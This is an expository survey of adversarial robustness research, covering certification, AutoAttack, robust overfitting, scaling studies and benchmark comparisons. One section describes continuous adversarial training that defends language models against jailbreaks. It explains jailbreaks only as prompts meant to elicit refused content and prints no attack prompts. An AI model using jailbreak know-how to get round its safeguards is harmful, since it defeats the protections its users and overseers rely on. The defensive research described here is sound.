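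If an attack succeeds on 45% of a set of test images, the robust risk on that set is at least 45%. A certificate gives an upper bound by proving that some balls contain no error. If it covers 30% of the images, the robust risk on the set is at most 70%. Neither method determines whether the balls around the remaining 25% contain errors. The Lipschitz bound from the section on low average error is a simple certificate.

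Convex relaxation gives tighter bounds than bounding each term separately. It replaces the graph of each ReLU unit, which is a bent line, with the smallest convex region that contains it, then finds the lowest score possible within these larger regions. If that score is positive, the network makes no error inside the ball. For example, let the score be 0.5 + max(0, x) − x for x between −1 and 1. Bounding the terms separately gives a lowest score of 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, which does not rule out an error. The relaxation keeps the constraint that the unit's output is at least x, so it finds the true minimum of 0.5. In deep networks, the looseness accumulates across layers, and the bound can be useless unless the network was trained to suit the relaxation.

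Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier. Given a model h, the smoothed model returns the label that h gives most often when one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input. If that label has a probability p above one half, then the smoothed model cannot change its answer within an ℓ2 distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The reason is closely related to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Moving the centre of the noise by a distance t lowers p most when the region with that label is a half-space, and even then p falls no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ).

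With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. For a CIFAR-10 image this covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.58/√3,072, or about 2.7/255, well short of the usual 8/255. A tester doesn't know p exactly and has to estimate it from samples. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, so the largest radius that this many samples can certify is about 0.80. Testing with random noise reveals very little about h itself, as the tiled cube showed, but it can establish, with high confidence, a radius within which the vote over noisy copies doesn't change.

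Croce and Hein (2020) say in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that provable defences of both kinds could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training on datasets such as CIFAR-10 with large perturbations. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a network that Wong and colleagues had trained for certification had 27.1% clean accuracy and 23.5% accuracy under PGD attack.

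### Broken defences and AutoAttack

Many published defences did well because they were tested against weak attacks. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues showed that seven defences from a single conference relied on obfuscated gradients. The epsilon-ball still contained misclassified inputs, but following the gradients no longer led to them. Zhang and colleagues list the robust accuracies of five CIFAR-10 defences under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues as 0%, 0%, 5%, 9% and 15%.

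A defence can mask its gradients unintentionally. Suppose a model's score for the correct class is 2 higher than for any other. Multiplying all its scores by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, so the true robust accuracy stays the same. But the gap is now 200, and the probability of another class is about e^(−200), or 10^(−87). 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model where nearly all the gradient entries were zero for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

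Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences in 2019, which ask researchers to adapt the attack to the defence, try different kinds of attack and check that the search has converged. Croce and Hein found that even papers trying to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong, and designed AutoAttack as a fixed test that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that maximises the cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size;
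- the same search with a loss that depends on the ratio of score differences, so multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect;
- an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- a random search that uses only the model's outputs and so does not depend on gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The automatic step size starts large and halves whenever progress slows, and the search then resumes from the best point so far. On 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, this strengthened the attack less than changing the loss did. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% under the automatic one. Switching the automatic version to the ratio loss lowered it to 48.5%.

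Croce and Hein then used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in nearly every case, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. Adversarial training was among the few approaches that had remained robust when attacked.

They present AutoAttack as a minimum requirement, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore lists two figures for each defence: the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). AutoAttack remains a common benchmark, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to compare models. Its main benefit is that it makes results from different papers comparable.

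### Balls around the embeddings of a prompt

Language models raise a further problem because text can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and a token can only be replaced by another token. Adversarial training can help a model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to make it produce content it should refuse. But searching over tokens for such prompts is slow, and training needs a new search at every update.

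*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) analyses continuous adversarial training, which takes less compute and puts the ball around each token's embedding, the vector of real numbers that a language model's first layer converts the token into. The method lets every embedding in a harmful prompt move by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, and uses PGD to find the changes that make a given harmful response most likely. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the embeddings can move by a combined ℓ2 distance of up to 10ε.

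The training loss has two parts. One rewards a high probability for a safe response relative to the harmful one on harmful prompts with perturbed embeddings. The other rewards the usual correct answer on ordinary, unperturbed prompts. As in TRADES, a weight sets the balance between robustness and normal performance. The search objective differs slightly from the training objective because it includes only the harmful response.

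Most points in the ball around a prompt's embeddings correspond to no text, and many prompts that a user could write lie outside it. A prompt with one token replaced stays in the ball only if the old and new tokens' embeddings are within ε of each other. A prompt with a token added is outside the ball at any radius, because the sequence has a different length. Even a perfect inner search would therefore give no guarantee against jailbreaks in ordinary text. Fu and Wang ask why the method nevertheless works against these jailbreaks.

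Fu and Wang's answer comes from a much simpler model, a linear transformer that learns regression tasks from examples in its input. They prove an upper bound on its error when an adversary changes some of the original inputs. The bound falls as the radius used for training in embedding space grows. They say that this "clearly explains" the method's success. That seems too strong, because the error need not fall when its upper bound does, and because the model's inputs are real-valued vectors, so the analysis leaves out the step from continuous changes to discrete tokens.

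The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. If it stretches one direction by a factor of 10, an embedding ball of radius 1 covers input changes of only 0.1 in that direction. Very small singular values also make the bound worse. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the variance of the singular values to the training loss. Across six language models and six kinds of jailbreak, the penalty gave a better balance between resistance and normal performance than the original method. Dékány and colleagues (2025) address the mismatch between embeddings and text more directly by training on both perturbed embeddings and actual jailbreak prompts.

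## Experiments on new points: when robustness on the training set does not carry over

Adversarial training searches only the balls around training examples, and a large network can learn to classify inputs correctly in nearly all of them. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD until it withstood the attack on almost every training image. Its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 percentage points lower than on training images, a difference called the robust generalisation gap. On MNIST, the same method gave a robust test accuracy of about 90%, with a small gap.

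The CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 87% of unperturbed test images, so its standard risk was about 13%. The attack showed that its robust risk was at least 53%, so its boundary error was at least 40%. Most of the failures were therefore on images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

The network was large enough to fit the training balls, and the optimiser found such a fit. But a function that is correct in the balls around nearly all images, not only these 50,000, may need a larger network or a different optimiser.

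### Smaller training sets and a thresholding layer

If a shortage of examples causes the gap, robust accuracy should keep rising as the training set grows. Schmidt and colleagues tested this on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the full SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. For each subset and test radius, they took the best result over several training radii and network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy.

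Part of that result is automatic, since robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The SVHN curves are more informative, because robust accuracy kept rising with extra images after clean accuracy had levelled off. The other two datasets are too small to show this as clearly.

Schmidt and colleagues then changed the MNIST network instead of the data. They replaced its first layer with a fixed one that turns each pixel value x into two numbers:

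max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, both numbers are zero for a black pixel and stay zero if an adversary brightens it by up to 0.1. A white pixel gives 0.9 and 0.1, which an adversary can lower to 0.8 and 0. The layer therefore removes any change within ε to the black background but lets changes to the white strokes through.

With this layer, networks needed far fewer images to become robust. Even standard training came close to the best published robustness at a radius of 0.1. The hand-built thresholds that failed completely for Madry and colleagues were tested at a larger radius, 0.3. The original network could have learned the same thresholds, so the new layer only reduced the range of functions it could represent. The number of images that robustness requires therefore depends on the network as well as on the data, and changing the network can shrink a gap that seems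 to come from having too few images.

### Robust overfitting

Longer training can make a network less robust on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust test accuracy throughout training. On CIFAR-10, they trained a wide network against 10-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They divided the learning rate by ten after 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and again after 150.

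Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8%. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The table compares each network's peak robustness with its average over the last five epochs.

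| Dataset | Norm and radius | Robust, best | Robust, end | Clean, at best | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

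In the first four rows, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the boundary error grew from 29.3% to 38.0%, which anyone monitoring only clean accuracy would have missed. The ImageNet figures are less precise. Rice and colleagues obtained them by continuing to train a released model, and its robust accuracy varied by about nine points over the last epochs.

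Robust overfitting shows up only on new images, unlike the catastrophic overfitting described in the previous section, which a stronger attack on the training images exposes.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from its most robust epoch. Choosing that epoch by test accuracy would overstate the network's robustness, so Rice and colleagues also chose it using 1,000 images held out from training. On a smaller network, this gave a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, close to the 53.3% from the epoch that did best on the test set.

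Early stopping also changes how to read the comparison between TRADES and PGD training. Zhang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 56.6% for TRADES and 47.0% for Madry and colleagues' network under the same attack. Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training early and reached 57.7%, using the same architecture and 20-step attack as TRADES. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from when each group stopped training. The 56.6% and 57.7% figures both come from epochs chosen on the test set, so that choice did not unfairly favour either method.

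Rice and colleagues also tried other common remedies for overfitting, including penalising large weights, blanking out a patch of each image, and training on blends of two images. With the best settings, these methods ended with robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2%, below the 53.1% from early stopping. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the decline in robust accuracy, and it reduced the peak. Wider networks were more robust at their peak and at the end of training, but their robustness still fell between the two.

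### Why robust test accuracy falls

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares training on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Robust overfitting is severe at the larger radii and much milder at 2/255. A good explanation has to account for this difference and for why clean accuracy usually does not degrade.

In 2022, Dong and colleagues proposed label noise as an explanation. Adversarial training gives every point in a ball the label of its centre. If the attack moves an image of a cat towards a dog, "cat" describes the new image less well, and the network may have to memorise the label to fit it. Larger balls contain more such points, which would explain why they lead to worse overfitting. Other researchers have looked at differences in loss between individual training examples, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features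 in Adversarial Training* looks at features that several classes share.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows individual test images from a network's most robust epoch to its last. Some images stay robust throughout, while others lose their robustness even though the network still classifies their unperturbed versions correctly. The paper concludes that the network keeps the useful features it has learned but also memorises noise in the training images, which an adversary can exploit.

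The second group loses robustness by definition, so its decline is not evidence for any explanation. The network still classifies these images correctly without a perturbation, which is more informative and agrees with the clean accuracies that Rice and colleagues measured. But this shows only that the decision boundary has moved closer to the images, and either memorised noise or the loss of a shared feature could have moved it.

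More and colleagues list further explanations, based on the stability of the training algorithm, the dynamics of training and the complexity of robust functions. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) mentions three remedies (extra adversarial examples, softer labels and small adversarial changes to the network's weights) and notes that researchers still explain and treat robust and catastrophic overfitting separately. Some remedies help. On RobustBench, a network trained with adversarial changes to its weights has a robust accuracy of 56.17%, compared with 53.08% for a TRADES network of the same architecture.

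### Unlabelled and generated images

If networks memorise their training images, more images should help. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues took unlabelled photographs, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and added them to the training set. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same method in the staircase problem.

Rice and colleagues tested the idea with 500,000 extra images. This was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping, raising the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%. The improvement still depended on stopping at the right moment, because late in training robust accuracy fluctuated widely between epochs and averaged 52.9%. Rice and colleagues attribute this to instability and saw no severe overfitting.

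Later gains have relied mainly on artificial images, as Tsilivis and colleagues also note. In 2023 Wang and colleagues (not the group that studied random noise) added 50 million images from a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise from random static. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 300 million in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

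On 2 April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network still topped RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The table gives the list's figures for the main advances leading up to it. The last column is the measured boundary error, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

| Network | Additional images | Clean | Robust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
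| Madry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10 |
| Rice and colleagues | none | 85.34% | 53.42% | 31.92 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.16 |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.56 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 |

The second network on the list scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. But RobustBench ranks networks by the strongest known attack, and a more specialised attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

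The networks in the table differ in size, so the additional images are not the only cause of the improvement. Comparing two networks of the same architecture is fairer. Carmon and colleagues' network reached 59.53% with 500,000 unlabelled photographs, while one by Wang and colleagues reached 67.31% with 20 million generated images.

This result complicates the idea that CIFAR-10 has too few images for robustness. RobustBench lists the networks trained on generated images as using no extra data. A generator trained only on the 50,000 original training images cannot add information about the classes beyond what those images contain. It can only present that information in a form that works better for adversarial training. At least part of the gap in the earlier experiments therefore came from how training used its data. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained one network on generated images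 alone, and it reached 71.7%.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether still more images and larger networks would eventually solve the problem. They trained wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and nearly always used each image only once. They also varied the quality of the images. To the results they fitted a formula of the form

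loss ≈ A/p^a + B/n^b + C,

where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of images and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. C is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. B and C depend on image quality, which the study measures by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images.

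The formula also predicted the losses for two sets of generated images that were not used to fit it. According to the fit, Wang and colleagues' best network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

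For perfect images, with an FID of zero, the fit gives a C of 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%; a second formula gives a C of 0.52. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10^21 for their best network. This would be impractical, since it would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then current.

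The 90% limit is much less certain than the predictions within the measured range, because it extrapolates computation by about nine orders of magnitude and image quality from an FID of 1.65 to zero. It also depends on the constants staying the same for different training methods, but every network in the study was a wide residual network trained with the TRADES loss and the same optimiser.

### People and the remaining errors

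Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could classify the 2,629 images, out of 10,000 in the test set, that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the perturbed versions, and the three people later classified the originals.

The people classified about 64% of the perturbed images correctly on average. Assuming they would also have been right on the other 7,371 images, where the attack on the network failed, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.31%. The human figure is very close to the fitted limit, which Bartoldson and colleagues regard as evidence that the limit is real.

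That agreement may be partly a coincidence. The 90.46% figure does not measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted the network. An attack designed to fool people might fool them more often. The participants also misclassified more than a tenth of the original images, which are only 32 pixels wide, so the perturbations did not cause all of their errors. The paper acknowledges that three members of the research team are a very small sample.

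The study is more useful for testing whether labels really change within the ball. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave it the original label, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, because the image now seemed to show a different object. In the rest, the object was no longer recognisable.

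At the usual radius of 8/255, about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images have a point in their epsilon-ball where people no longer see the original class. The true share may be higher, because AutoAttack stops when it fools the network and does not look for images that fool people. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can also produce invalid images, which supports the label-noise explanation of robust overfitting.

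But invalid images account for only 28% of the network's errors, so most of the errors must have another cause. In the other 1,902 cases, at least some people still see the right class in the perturbed image. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The remaining possible causes are too little data, too small a network and poor optimisation, and we cannot determine from these experiments how much each contributes. In the fitted formula, a larger n can make up for a smaller p. A network half the size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss, so the same error can be attributed to too few parameters or too few images. Optimisation is just as hard to separate from data. In the simulations by Tsilivis and colleagues, changing only the optimiser shifted the robust generalisation gap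 by more than 20 points on the same examples.

The constant C doesn't resolve the question either. The study held the architecture and training method nearly fixed, so C combines any errors they cause with the errors on invalid images. On MNIST, a single fixed layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness, and nobody could have predicted this from a scaling study of the original network.

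## Surveys of released models: data, scale and the cost in clean accuracy

Experiments with generated data showed that adversarial training works better with more images. Standard training has used far more images than any of those experiments, up to tens of billions. Researchers can use released models to test whether that much data makes models robust even when training doesn't search ε-balls. They can also compare the clean accuracy of robust and standard models across hundreds of networks. But released models differ in architecture, size, data and training method all at once, so a survey is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment that changes only the objective.

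### Thirty-six models on harder images

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image classifiers on ImageNet, none of them adversarially trained. The models had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Some, such as ResNet-50, learned from labelled photographs. Self-supervised models such as DINOv2 learned from unlabelled ones, and contrastive models such as CLIP learned to match photographs with their captions.

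The survey changed the test images in six ways:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- semi-transparent circles, diamonds and similar patterns laid over the image;
- a second, more varied family of such patterns;
- objects cut out and pasted onto black or noisy backgrounds;
- 19 common corruptions, such as blur and snow, at five strengths;
- paintings, embroidery and other artistic versions of the same objects.

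For each model it reports an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change.

None of these tests searches an ε-ball. The colour shifts are random, the patterns do not depend on the model, and the artistic versions are different pictures. Each test therefore measures average error on a harder distribution, and a model could pass all six and still have an error in every ball. The changes are also far larger than the usual radii. Even the faintest circle pattern can change a pixel by up to 50/255, more than twelve times the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255. The "worst-case analysis" in an appendix only picks the most damaging of the patterns tested.

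On these tests, more data and larger models both helped. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted one line for each:

attack success rate ≈ 55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(training images)

attack success rate ≈ 141.2 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters)

A tenfold increase in data is associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of about 13. Across the survey's range of training-set sizes, the line for data falls from about 36% to 23%.

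But larger models usually train on more data, so each line includes part of the other's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the drop per tenfold increase was 12.53 points for model size and 0.46 for data. On that estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images without changing the model's size would gain 2 points.

That probably understates the effect of data. Two CLIP models of the same size, trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion images selected by the same method, had average attack success rates of 27.1% and 24.3%, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. For BEiTv2, a self-supervised model, fine-tuning on 14 million images instead of 1.2 million lowered the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%. The joint fit may hide such gains because the largest datasets come mostly from the web. At a given dataset size, models trained on web data failed about 7 points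 more often than the others.

The exceptions to the trend are large. The biggest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two contrastive SigLIP models came close but used about 155 times as many images. A Swin network trained on only 14 million labelled images reached 16.8%, while most CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets would predict. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality and architecture matter more than scale. The survey cannot separate those two factors, since DINOv2 differs from CLIP in both its images and its training method. The 36 models are also not independent, since 12 are versions of CLIP.

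Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images, half of which had a pattern over them. On a ten-class test with a different and much denser pattern, accuracy rose from 26% to 87%. The protection did not carry over well to patterns in new colours. Like training with random noise, this is ordinary ERM on a wider distribution, and it helps with perturbations that resemble those in the training set.

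### The same model families under attack

DINOv2, the best family in that survey, has almost no robustness to a worst-case search. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three sizes of DINOv2 on image retrieval, the task of finding pictures that match a query. Under each of three attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 3/255, the retrieval score fell below 1.6% for all three sizes. Scores this close to zero can't show whether a larger model would do better at a smaller radius. In the survey by Zimmerli and colleagues, larger DINOv2 models were clearly more robust than smaller ones. But in an anomaly detector with its own defence, described in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), the smallest of the three sizes did best under PGD at 8/255.

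CLIP also loses all its accuracy under attack. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard CLIP model had an average clean accuracy of 61.4% across eight datasets, but 0.0% on each under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) report that a larger CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 0% under attack at the same radius. Sampled corruptions do much less damage. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that blurring images as if through frosted glass lowers the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model of similar design by only 9.4%.

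The larger CLIP model was trained on 400 million captioned images. A standard RobustBench network trained only on CIFAR-10 also scores 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The datasets and radii differ, but this evidence suggests that standard training on thousands of times more data doesn't produce measurable robustness at the usual radii.

Adversarial training at a similar scale does improve robustness. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images. They compared it with TeCoA and FARE, two methods that need less compute because they adversarially fine-tune a finished CLIP model on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs that is harder for most models. All attacks have an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

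| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ObjectNet, clean | ObjectNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 71.7% | 0% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 43.9% | 9.7% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

ΔCLIP is a larger network than the other three and was trained on different images and captions, so adversarial training from the start doesn't account for all of its advantage over TeCoA and FARE. But size and data can't explain the gap between 0% and 60%, because standard models fail whatever their size and training data.

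### How hard the attack searches

Pretrained models differ in robustness when the radius is small enough. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 42 of them, each with a linear classifier trained on top, mostly at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is a root-mean-square change of about a sixth of one grey level. The study measures the share of correctly classified images that survived PGD, where survival means that the correct class still scored higher than the class that was runner-up on the clean image.

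The results depended heavily on the number of PGD steps. One vision transformer, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its images after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. A smaller transformer trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, lost just 2 points. Of the 42 models, 17 lost at least 20 points, and survival after 10 steps did not predict which ones (rank correlation −0.006). A survey that used the short attack could therefore rank the models wrongly. But the longer attack raised the computing time from about 2 to 41 GPU-hours.

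Huang and colleagues also tested four adversarially trained models, and none of them lost accuracy when the attack grew from 10 to 200 steps. For each image, they divided the margin by the largest drop in the margin that the gradient at that image predicts within the ball. This is a local version of the ratio between the margin and Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The typical ratio was 4 to 39 higher in the robust models than in standard models of the same architecture, which puts the boundary far enough away that extra attack steps make little difference.

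At larger radii, the choice of attack matters even for robust models. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report the accuracy of four robust ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images at 4/255. Accuracy is 1.6 to 4.3 points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack. The four models rank in the same order under both attacks, but a gap of that size could easily reverse the order of two models with closer scores if their developers had used different attacks.

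Some results are hard to interpret for this reason. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attacked two models that answer questions about images and found that robustness did not follow accuracy on standard benchmarks. As the perturbations grew, the accuracy of one model, Llama 3.2 Vision, levelled off about 10 percentage points below its clean accuracy. The model may be that stable, but a larger ball contains every point of a smaller one and many more, so the search may instead have stopped finding errors that exist.

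### What robust models cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the robust model's clean accuracy but not that of a comparable standard model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The gap is the robust model's clean accuracy minus that of a standard reference, so a negative gap means the robust model is less accurate on clean data.

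The size of the gap depends on what the robust model is compared with. VanillaBench compares robust models with the best and median results from Papers with Code, a public collection of published results, and with the best result available in the year the robust model appeared. It also matches 184 of the models with a standard network of the same architecture. For 94 of these, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact network and used a related one instead. The last column of the table excludes these substitutes.

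| Dataset and radius | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to exact architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

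The gap to the best standard model matters to someone choosing a system to deploy, but it reflects differences in architecture and data as well as the accuracy lost to robust training. The exact matches come closer to isolating that loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their average gap is 7.9 points, the same loss that Madry and colleagues measured when they trained one wide network with both standard and robust training. Only 9 models have exact matches in the ℓ2 row, and only 10 in the CIFAR-100 row.

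With the substitutes included, the CIFAR-100 gap is 17.5 points, but that figure seems to contain an error. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and VanillaBench puts it 20.21 points below its substitute. That implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%, which is the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another standard network of the same family reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would reduce the robust network's gap to about 5.6 points.

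Robust models lose the least clean accuracy at the ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which Bunzel attributes to the weaker attack. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than three times that radius. VanillaBench claims in a figure caption that some robust models in this group match or exceed the standard reference of 99.44%, but the highest clean accuracy for the group in the paper's tables is 95.74%. That model is 0.40 points ahead of a standard network only because the comparison uses a smaller substitute, with 40 layers instead of 70 and half the width. When the architectures match exactly, the closest robust model is 0.84 points behind.

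One robust ImageNet model has clean accuracy 0.39 points higher than that of an exactly matched reference model. Many of the ImageNet reference models were trained with older recipes, so a better recipe may explain the difference.

The captions also give robust accuracies of 27% to 64% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, whereas the text reports a top score of 75.28%. The captions are probably left over from an earlier draft, because according to one of them no model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, yet the average is 87.5%. The 75.28% is higher than the leaderboard's top score in the previous section because VanillaBench uses only AutoAttack, not the strongest known attack. On ImageNet, the top VanillaBench score is 62.12%, for a Swin-L network, which is close to the 62.3% that Reznik and colleagues list for another robust Swin-L.

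### What the clean-accuracy gap leaves out

Robust and standard models with the same architecture can still differ in their training data. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 used additional data, not counting those trained on generated images, while many of the standard reference models used only the original 50,000 images. With the same extra images, the standard models would probably be more accurate, and the gap in clean accuracy would be larger. The reference accuracies are also uncertain by a point or more. VanillaBench lists a standard WideResNet-28-10 at 96.0% on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists one at 94.78%.

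Differences between models can also hide the trade-off. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, about 6 points above the average for all 98. These ten are mostly larger and trained on more images, which improves both scores, so their higher clean accuracy doesn't show that making a network more robust makes it more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the weight on robustness within one network, clean accuracy fell as robustness rose.

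The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the test images. VanillaBench measures clean accuracy only on the dataset the robust model was trained for. On ImageNet, TeCoA scores less than a point below the CLIP model it started from, which has 75.5% clean accuracy. On ObjectNet it loses 29 points, from 68.9% to 39.6%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels preserved accuracy on ImageNet but damaged much of what CLIP had learned from its larger dataset. ΔCLIP avoids most of this damage and loses 1.8 points on ImageNet. That figure may understate the loss from robust training, because a standard model of the same size trained on the same data might score higher than the CLIP model in the table.

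Robust training improves clean performance on some tasks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used CLIP and DINO models to judge how similar two images look. Without further training for this task, the robust versions were more accurate than the standard ones, even on unperturbed images.
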